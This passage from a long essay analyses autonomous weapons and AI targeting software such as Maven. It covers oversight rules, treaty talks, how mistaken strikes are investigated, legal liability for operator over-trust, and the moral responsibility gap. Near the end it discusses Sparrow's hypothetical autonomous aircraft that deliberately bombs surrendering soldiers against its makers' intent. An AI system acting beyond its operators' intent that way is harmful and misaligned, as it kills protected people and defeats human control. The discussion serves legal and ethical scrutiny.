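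Retraining undermines these test results. Suppose engineers add pictures of snow-covered tanks to the training data because the weapon fails to recognise them. This changes numbers throughout the network, and the new version may recognise those tanks but start mistaking snow-covered buses for them. Project Maven's engineers updated their software several times within about a week of its first trials. An autonomous weapon updated that often would need thousands of new test encounters each time, or its users would have to rely on results from an older version.

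A military can reduce the problem by freezing the software before each mission and repeating a fixed set of tests after every change. But if engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same tests, passing gradually becomes weaker evidence that the network is reliable. Lawyers also have to decide which changes require a new review. Adding propane tanks to a target list that had contained only armoured vehicles may take a small file and no new hardware, but the weapon will then attack a civilian object.

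### The American directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still in force in the spring of 2026. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and to submit an annual report on autonomous weapons until 2029. The defence act for the 2026 budget year also requires notice of any waiver.

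The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A 2018 US government paper explains that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary with the weapon, the place and the kind of fighting. Officers may exercise this judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they don't see the particular target.

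Other, more specific provisions require developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and limitations, which directly guards against over-trust if the training accurately describes its failures.

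Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before units receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, which is when people are most tempted to trust an unfinished system. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack. The exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery in its automatic mode, though one killed two British airmen in 2003. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon.

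### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It means that people should understand and influence a weapon enough to decide on the use of force and answer for it. An officer who approves a name after checking only that the target is male does not have meaningful control, but engineers can't work out from the word "meaningful" what to build.

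*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most influential philosophical account of such control and sets two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would call off an attack because a child is standing beside the tank, the weapon meets the condition only if the child's presence also stops it. A drone that can recognise propane tanks but not people could not stop for the child, though its users could partly make up for that by sending it only where there are no people.

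The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects. Over-trust can prevent this condition from being met, even when the paperwork names someone as responsible. An officer who believes that a drone can fly round buildings, when it often can't, doesn't understand what the weapon can do. Its developer may understand that, but know nothing about the street where the officer plans to use it.

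On this account, control doesn't require a person to press a button for each attack. A torpedo that finds a warship by its sound in an empty stretch of sea might meet both conditions, while a decision-support system with a hurried reviewer might fail them. An advantage of the theory is that it explains why human approval can be worthless. But the tracking condition is difficult to test, because no weapon can respond to every reason a decent commander might have, and the theory gives no figure for how many failures are too many. The advance limits are more practical because an inspector can check a boundary or a timer setting, but a weapon could stay within all of them and still kill a family inside the boundary.

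### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has proposed legal rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, ban those that target people directly, and restrict all others. After the November 2026 weapons conference, it again urged states to adopt such rules, Anews reports.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would apply to a system whose users can't explain or foresee what it will attack. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path. But a long-range shell can also land far from its target, so a treaty would have to specify how much uncertainty to allow. A weapon that keeps learning after launch is the clearest candidate for the ban, since nobody can test the version that will attack before it is launched.

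One argument for banning weapons that target people is that a soldier can surrender within seconds, while a tank remains military equipment. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to a machine deciding that a person should die. Critics can answer that vehicles contain people too, so the distinction is less clear than it seems, and that a machine guarding a base against infantry might make fewer mistakes than a frightened sentry. Nobody has published field results that would settle whether such a machine makes fewer mistakes.

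For the remaining weapons, the ICRC's 2021 position calls for limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on where forces use them, such as only where there are no civilians. It also calls for supervision that lets people intervene in time, and would restrict targets to objects that are military by their nature, like tanks or air-defence radars. This last restriction would have ruled out the Zaporizhzhia drone's use of software to search for propane tanks as targets, because a propane tank isn't military by nature. A ban on targeting people would not have stopped it.

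The restrictions would have a military drawback. An army could no longer send such weapons after an ordinary lorry carrying ammunition, because only its current use makes the lorry a lawful target. A person would have to choose it. That drawback seems acceptable, because a lorry carrying flour can look the same.

### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

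In 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be binding. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft at the group's September session and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Diplomats doubted at the time whether the talks could succeed, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations.

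The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. In the early hours of 21 November the states agreed instead that the experts should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

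The experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks the wording leaves room for more delay. He seems right, because a state that opposes binding rules can withhold its consent again at the end of the two years.

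Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian, as summarised by RBC-Ukraine, said that the Russians deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, since the United States also opposed a binding treaty and had suggested taking five years just to agree on a mandate.

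### The arguments over a treaty

More than 100 states want new law because they think these weapons raise problems that existing rules don't solve. RBC-Ukraine lists China, Iran and Ukraine among those that support a protocol or are ready to support one. Ukraine's position is striking because it is testing such weapons in a war for survival. Supporting a protocol may not restrict China much, because in 2022 it proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons, which, among other features, can't be stopped once they start.

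South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the same article. Some delegates argued that the existing law of armed conflict is enough. It does apply, and an army that sent a drone to a busy petrol station without checking the target would already have to justify itself under that law. But states, including the leading military powers, disagree about what the law requires of an autonomous weapon's user, including whether she must finish verifying the target before launch. Those powers can hardly call the law clear while they disagree, and a treaty could settle the question.

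In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States also argued that autonomy can reduce civilian harm, for example by guiding weapons more accurately or making them destroy themselves after a set time. A broad ban might prevent some of these improvements. This argument is stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against the ICRC's proposal, which would still allow a missile-defence battery and would require timers and boundaries.

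The objection that limits can't be verified is harder to answer. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a pilot can look much like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. A government that keeps the rules might fear that its enemy is cheating. Inspectors could ask for mission logs and target profiles after a suspicious strike, but a state at war would be reluctant to hand them over. The objection is somewhat weaker because the law already contains many duties that outsiders can't check in advance, including the duty to verify a target.

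Supporters of a treaty also worry that these weapons will spread. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain autonomous weapons that target people. Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer costs only a few hundred dollars, which makes this believable. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the computer in Russia and can't track what resellers do with it. A treaty wouldn't stop that trade, but it might keep states from producing finished weapons in large numbers, which tend to spread to others.

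The consensus rule may push supporters to negotiate elsewhere. The convention has adopted no new law regulating a weapon in 30 years, according to RBC-Ukraine, although a 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. The ban on cluster munitions took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008, but its supporters negotiated it outside the convention and without the United States, Russia or China.

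A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would at first bind mainly states that already accept its rules. It could still influence other states, because allies fighting alongside a member would have to plan around its restrictions and manufacturers might lose customers. The 1997 landmine ban had these effects, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack.

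## Investigating a mistaken strike and finding who answers in law

Treaties and directives can restrain an army only if somebody can find out what its people and machines did in a mistaken strike. A crater and missile fragments may show who fired but not what was on the operator's screen, and her legal position can depend on that.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

In the strike on the pickup truck, the software labelled an irrigation pipe a launcher. The investigator needs the video and intelligence reports as they were that day, since somebody may have corrected them afterwards. She also needs the same version of the software with the same settings. If engineers have retrained it since, the new version may label the pipe correctly, and the operator's mistake will then look harder to explain than it was.

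| Record | What it helps to establish | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and reports | Whether evidence of the mistake was available in time | People judge the strike by what they learned later |
| Software version, settings and output | Whether the software made the error or repeated somebody's bad data | Engineers can't reproduce the error |
| Copy of the operator's screen | Whether she could see a warning | The operator and the manufacturer blame each other |
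| Log of what she opened, and when | How long the review took and what it covered | Nobody can tell a real check from a quick click |
| Orders, targets for output and staffing | Whether she had the time and authority to refuse | The last person to touch the system takes all the blame |

These records aren't enough to determine whether a careful person would have stopped the strike. Anyone who already knows that the driver was a farmer will tend to find the warning obvious. The investigator can reduce this bias by showing the saved screen to other trained operators who haven't heard about the strike. The screen should be mixed with other recommendations, most of them correct, and the operators should have the same time limit. If 17 out of 20 reject the target, the operator who approved it probably fell below the normal standard. If only three reject it, the screen, the training or the time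 limit is a likelier cause, and punishing the operator won't stop the next one from making the same mistake. The volunteers have a slight advantage because they are rested and know that somebody is watching them.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

After an American strike killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in February 2024, the US military couldn't say whether software had helped to choose the target. American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), based on a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that the strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi, whose brother Anmar identified his remains.

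Centcom's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, had publicly credited Maven with helping to find the targets. Two years later, a Centcom spokesperson told the reporters that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm. It found that their main purpose is to decide whether a strike harmed civilians, and that they have not examined the technology used to choose the target. If investigators never look for software, finding no indication of it is very weak evidence that nobody used it.

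Moore told Bloomberg (2024) that Maven helped to find potential targets but not to verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. If so, somebody could have recorded who made each check and what they looked at. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that its AI should be traceable, with methods and data that others can audit.

The missing record doesn't prove that Maven contributed to al-Rawi's death. The car may have been the intended target, and he may have been a bystander whom nobody noticed. In that case, the software could have identified the car correctly. An investigator would want to know whether staff looked for people nearby or assumed the street was empty because nothing on it was marked. Without a log, she can't tell over-trust from an ordinary failure to see someone in the dark.

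Other basic facts are uncertain. Airwars notes that the American-led coalition admitted in a December 2024 report to killing two civilians that night. The report doesn't distinguish between deaths in Iraq and Syria. Most sources said that al-Rawi and another man who died, Sattar al-Jughaifi, belonged to no armed group, but one source listed both men as martyrs of a militia brigade.

In January 2025 the Pentagon sent the family a letter of condolence, which did not explain the strike or indicate who would answer for it. Al-Rawi's brother says the US military paid them nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing their house.

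The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Project Maven, has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The notice could help future investigators if it stays attached when staff copy a finding into a target file. It wouldn't cover a case where software only flagged a car and an analyst wrote the report herself, so the system would also have to log its suggestions.

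### An operator who ignores a warning

A complete record wouldn't settle who is legally responsible. Suppose the investigator of the pickup strike has one, and it shows that an amber line on the operator's screen read "second camera disagrees". The operator approved the attack after 40 seconds without watching the second camera's video, which would have taken 20 seconds. The missile killed the driver and two passengers, all farm workers.

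The unit allowed reviewers one minute for each target. Amber warning lines appeared on 300 of every 1,000 recommendations. Of those 300, 15 (5 per cent) were wrong, compared with five (about 0.7 per cent) of the other 700. An operator who ignored every amber line would still be right 19 times out of 20 when one appeared, so she might easily come to see them as a nuisance. She would also approve the 15 wrong attacks they had flagged in every 1,000 recommendations.

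### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally couldn't try an American operator for a strike in Iraq, because neither country has joined the court. If it could try her, its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, would generally require proof of intent and knowledge. To convict her of intentionally attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to prove that she directed an attack at civilians and meant them to be its target.

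Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, concludes that accepting a machine's mistake will usually defeat this charge. If the operator believes that the truck is a launcher, she doesn't know that the people in it are civilians or mean to attack civilians. She would be much easier to convict if she recognised the software's error and used it as cover for killing someone she knew to be a farmer.

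Her carelessness doesn't change this. Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. An absurd belief can still count as evidence that she is lying. If the log showed that she had watched a clear picture of the pipe on the second camera for half a minute, judges might doubt that she ever took it for a launcher. The mistake must also be relevant to the crime. It would not be a defence if she meant to kill one civilian and the software directed her to another, because she still intended to attack a civilian.

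The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that the ICC treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The operator would be wilfully blind if she realised that the truck was very probably civilian and left the second video closed so that she could deny knowing it. Coco notes that the court hasn't adopted this reading, and that even if it did, the operator might still lack the intention to attack civilians.

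Over-trust can also defeat a charge of causing excessive civilian harm. Suppose the truck really was a launcher, but 30 people were sheltering behind a nearby wall and the software hadn't marked them. On Coco's reading, the court's detailed definition of the crime requires the operator to have judged for herself that the expected harm was excessive. If she assumed nobody was there, she would not have made that judgement.

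If the system had been set to attack unless she stopped it, the prosecutor would also have to argue that a person who fails to press a stop button "directs" an attack, which is debatable.

### The dispute over recklessness

A court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt could convict more operators. A person acts recklessly if she sees a real risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway without a good reason. According to the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, recklessness is enough for the grave breach of wilfully attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed that view, including in its case against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo.

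The ICC has been stricter. In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba held that a defendant must be almost certain that the prohibited result will follow. Later judgments have accepted the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent, but Coco reads them as requiring that the defendant at least knew civilians were in the area.

| What the operator thinks | Rome Statute | A court that accepts recklessness | An offence of negligence |
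|---|---|---|---|
| She knows it is a farm truck | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, though a graver charge would fit |
| She reads the warning and thinks the truck may well be civilian | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| She reads the warning but sincerely assumes the software has resolved it | Not guilty | Not guilty if she saw no real risk | Possibly guilty |
| She never notices the warning | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty |

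An operator who takes the warning seriously is therefore easier to convict than one who trusts the software so completely that she never doubts it. Widening the law to cover recklessness doesn't remove this problem, because a reckless person must still be aware of the risk. The change would matter more for someone who knows that a system makes mistakes and accepts them, as one Israeli officer told reporters he did with Lavender.

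Negligence would cover the trusting operator. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, defines it roughly as failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person in the same situation would have noticed. The failure must also be a gross departure from reasonable care. A 5 per cent chance of killing civilians is substantial, and our operator could have watched the video and still met her time limit. But in her situation, amber lines appeared 300 times in every 1,000 recommendations, nearly always on correct targets. If most of her colleagues would have done the same, her lawyer could argue that she acted as a reasonable operator would. A court could find the whole unit's habit unreasonable, but that finding would also implicate whoever allowed the habit to form.

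Jens Ohlin has proposed a separate crime of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider going further, by criminalizing negligence or by imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. Sentences would be lighter than for intentional crimes. He cites an early experiment in which people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their decisions, though the effect is less certain according to later reviews. He also suggests requiring operators to explain why they approved a target or let an attack proceed.

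Strict liability for operators seems unfair, because it would punish them for errors that no feasible check could have revealed. It might also make them reject correct warnings of incoming missiles. A negligence offence is easier to justify, as long as the court examines how long the operator had to decide and the quality of the warnings as closely as the operator's conduct.

### The commander who set the time limit

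The commander in this case approved the one-minute limit and left the amber lines unchanged after they had become easy to ignore. Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to fit her conduct. It makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" can cover negligence.

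But the rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. If the operator committed none because her mistake was honest, the commander is not liable under the rule. Even if both were careless, neither may be guilty of a war crime.

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed to get round this by treating "crime" in this rule as a prohibited act, whether or not anyone who carried it out had a guilty mind. A commander could then answer even for what an autonomous weapon did. Coco calls this a minority view with no support so far in practice or case law. It also depends on treating command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting one's duty, which lawyers dispute.

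A prosecutor could instead charge the commander over her own orders. Suppose she knew from tests that 2 per cent of recommended targets would be civilian, and she ordered attacks on 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 was civilian is about one in 600 million (0.98¹⁰⁰⁰), so she was practically certain that some attacks would hit civilians. But the chance that any particular truck was civilian was only 2 per cent, far short of certainty.

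It is unclear which of these figures should decide her guilt. If a court looked only at each truck, she could accept a predictable number of wrongful deaths without knowing enough to be guilty. If it added up the whole campaign, almost every commander in a long war would be guilty, since some mistakes are nearly certain. A better test might be whether she knew of an easy way to prevent mistakes, such as making the software play the second video before it accepts an approval, and refused to use it. This test resembles the duty to take feasible precautions, but the Rome Statute doesn't make a breach of that duty a crime by itself.

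### Military discipline

An army can punish carelessness that isn't a war crime. Under American military law, neglecting a duty is an offence even when the neglect isn't deliberate. Superiors can also reprimand soldiers or remove them from their posts without a trial. Our operator's defence would be weak if standing orders told her to open the second video whenever an amber line appeared, but much stronger if they told her to clear the queue and accept high-scoring targets.

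Senior commanders can be easier to discipline than to hold criminally liable. A general can lose his command for running a poor review process even if no subordinate committed a crime. After an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel, then the head of U.S. Central Command, said that the term "war crime" is normally reserved for intentional acts.

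Investigations of mistaken strikes have inconsistent results. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike, after the Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake but found no violation of the law. The people who decide whether to punish an operator may also have approved the software and procedure she used. If so, they have a reason to blame her or to conclude that nobody was at fault.

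### When the state itself is responsible

A state can be responsible for the farm workers' deaths even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare made a warring state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to compensate for violations. Under later rules from the UN's International Law Commission, the claimant has to show that conduct attributable to the state broke one of its legal duties. The state must then make full reparation.

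State responsibility fits the pickup case better than criminal law does, because the claimant doesn't have to identify one person who knew everything. The state had to do everything feasible to verify the target, and watching a 20-second video was feasible. The operator and the commander who set up her job both acted for the state. Over-trust is no defence for the state, because the failure to check is itself the breach.

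Finding a court is much harder. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. In 2012 the court held that a state is immune in other countries' courts for what its armed forces do in an armed conflict. American law bars negligence claims against the government if they arise from wartime combat or arise abroad.

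Iran was able to sue over the Vincennes's attack on Flight 655, an airliner the ship had misidentified, under treaties that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over certain disputes. In 1996, before any judgment, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States never admitted liability, and no one had to prove what the captain knew for the families to be paid.

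A state's claim against another state can succeed even if records are missing. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. A future court might similarly draw conclusions against an army that kept no log of its software. A criminal court can't do this as readily, since gaps in the evidence normally favour the defendant.

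### Suing the manufacturer

The families might instead sue the company that built the software. They could argue that the amber line was too faint, that the system issued too many warnings or that "launcher" looked like a fact when it was a guess. In an ordinary product case, a warning that most users ignore could be evidence of bad design.

In the United States, military suppliers have a strong defence. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash because he couldn't get out through a hatch that opened outwards. His father sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a supplier isn't liable under state law for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

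The software company could easily fail one of these conditions. If the Pentagon bought a commercial product and never specified how warnings should look, it arguably never approved a precise design. If the company knew from its own tests that users ignored amber lines and didn't tell the military, it failed to disclose a danger. But if officers asked for the amber line, tested it and accepted it, the defence would probably succeed even though the design was bad.

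The ban on suing the government over combat is a further obstacle. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. It reasoned that the military owes no duty of care to those it attacks in authorised combat, and that letting people sue the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly. The relatives claimed that Aegis was defective, so their case closely resembles a claim over targeting software. Courts may be less protective of a company that broke its contract or disobeyed military instructions.

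A manufacturer's contract can also leave the government responsible for the data, as Palantir's contract for Maven reportedly does. Such a term mainly applies between the manufacturer and the government, and the relatives of people killed in a strike never agreed to it. The relatives would still need evidence of what the software did, and the government can ask a court to exclude that evidence as a state secret.

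### What followed the strike on Minab

The inquiries into the strike on the Minab school show that responsibility can be hard to establish even when investigators know whose missiles hit the building. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times. A preliminary internal review had reached much the same conclusion by early March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered the full investigation, although Centcom had carried out the strike.

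In May, Cooper told Congress that he was committed to transparency. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Cooper conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But on 14 July President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

Lawmakers had demanded the findings a day earlier, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). CNN also reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Investigators had interviewed service members involved, but the public still had no results.

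On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd, for which Centcom denies responsibility. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

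Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States had intentionally targeted the school building. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the building was the intended point of impact and that no missile meant for the neighbouring base had strayed. A crew can intentionally target a building without knowing that it is a school, so the finding is compatible with Trump's statement in June that nobody had purposefully attacked a girls' school.

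The mission alleges recklessness. It concluded that the failure to update the database and confirm the building's use went beyond negligence. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it wrote that the United States directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Such awareness might be enough under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, but it would probably fall short of the near certainty that the ICC required in the Bemba case.

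The finding also concerns a state, but a criminal court would need an individual defendant. The analyst who noticed the changes to the site in 2019 may never have seen the February 2026 target list, and the staff who approved the list may never have seen the analyst's note. A court can't convict someone by adding together what different people knew. If the last reviewers sincerely expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, their over-trust could protect them from conviction for the reasons Coco gives. The case would be stronger against a senior officer who knew many entries were out of date and still ordered staff to hurry. Nobody has shown publicly that there was such an officer.

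A fact-finding mission can't bring criminal charges, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is much lower than the standard for a conviction. Prosecutors in national or international courts could use its findings. The ICC currently has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the war, but that would also expose its own forces to investigation.

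The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report and said its own investigation was still under way. The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In these replies, officials attacked the council and did not explain what anyone had done to check the building. They could fairly object that the mission had no access to American target files, but the unanswered letters weaken that complaint.

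In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the internal report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delays "disgraceful". A clause in the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, because the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing although officials say it has been all but complete for months. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of this report and others on civilian harm.

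Some members of Congress tried to hold the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, personally accountable for the strike. In September the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach him. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the resolution tied the strike to Hegseth's decisions to dismantle civilian-harm teams and remove senior military lawyers. The House blocked the effort in November, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Impeachment can remove an official for decisions that made mistakes more likely, without proof that he knew about a particular target. But members vote on it as politicians, and the outcome doesn't determine whether the strike was lawful.

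Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said its top priority would be vigorous oversight of the Pentagon, including over the war, according to AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. The committee would need any logs from Maven, as well as the report, to find out whether over-trust contributed to the strike at Minab.

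### War torts and payment without fault

The victims of some strikes would have no legal claim even if every record were public and a court were willing to hear them. If the operator had watched the second video and it had also shown something that looked like a launcher, the state might have done everything feasible. Nobody would then have broken the law, even though the strike killed the farm workers.

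In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. She drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when tort law developed in response to machine injuries that criminal law handled badly. A 2022 article with the same title goes much further and would make states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict, whether their acts were lawful or unlawful and whatever weapon they used.

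One precedent outside war is a 1972 treaty that requires a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object causes on the ground, without proof of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars but did not admit liability under the treaty.

Requiring states to pay for mistaken strikes even when no one is at fault could give armed forces a reason to spend more time on review. In an earlier example, longer reviews of 1,000 targets took about 494 extra hours and prevented eight wrong strikes. If each strike would have killed three civilians and the state had to pay $300,000 per death, the reviews would save it $7.2 million. At $200 an hour, the extra work would cost less than $100,000. A state would also have less reason to argue that its operator made an honest mistake, because that wouldn't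 change the payment.

Critics can reply that money is a weak deterrent for a rich country at war. The Pentagon could pay $7.2 million out of a budget of hundreds of billions and treat it as a running cost. Poorer states might be unable to pay. Under the broader proposal, a country defending itself against an invasion could owe large sums for lawful strikes, unless the treaty made the aggressor pay. Governments might also pay to avoid admitting wrongdoing, though war torts are meant to exist alongside prosecutions.

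Claims would still be hard to prove. Investigators may be unable to reach a bombed town for months, and the parties will dispute whether a dead man was a civilian, as with the militia listing in al-Rawi's case. Some claims may be dishonest. Insurance schemes and past compensation commissions have dealt with similar problems through fixed sums and relaxed standards of evidence. The political objection is harder to overcome, because the states that carry out most air strikes would have to agree to pay compensation. In 2019 the US Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians harmed by American forces, but it did not accept a legal duty to pay.

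The narrower version would be easier for states to accept, but it fits the problem of over-trust less well. It covers only autonomous weapons, and a person approved the attack on the farm workers, so it wouldn't help their families. Extending it to all AI-assisted strikes would require claimants to prove that AI had assisted, which the al-Rawi family couldn't have done when Centcom claimed not to know. The 2022 proposal avoids this difficulty because it applies to any type of weapon. But Anmar al-Rawi told Airwars that there had to be "some sort of recognition and apology", and a state could pay under a no-fault system without offering either.

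## Whether anyone is morally responsible for the machine's mistake

A state can compensate a victim's family without having done anything wrong, but an apology for a wrong makes sense only if somebody committed one. After some strikes, it may be true that no one involved chose the victim or could have foreseen the death. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when blame seems due but no person meets the conditions for bearing it. Moral responsibility is separate from criminal guilt, since an operator can deserve blame for carelessness that breaks no law.

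### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. An operator who follows the manual knows what the machine will do, so she answers for the result. If the machine departs from the manual because of a fault in its construction, the manufacturer answers for it. In both cases, the person to blame could know the relevant facts and control what happened. If nobody could do both, nobody is to blame. For example, if a technician steers a vehicle on Mars with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss.

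A machine that keeps learning while in use can escape the control of both its maker and its operator. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes to improve, and its maker can't predict which ones. The operator can't properly supervise a machine that reacts faster than she does or has information she lacks. Matthias thinks societies won't give up such machines, and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control.

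In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an intelligent, uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns and chooses for itself will make choices they never intended, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander's order didn't determine what the aircraft did.

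Sparrow also rules out blaming the machine. He thinks blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but he doubts that a robot could suffer in a way that matters. If it could, its death would matter as much as a soldier's, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

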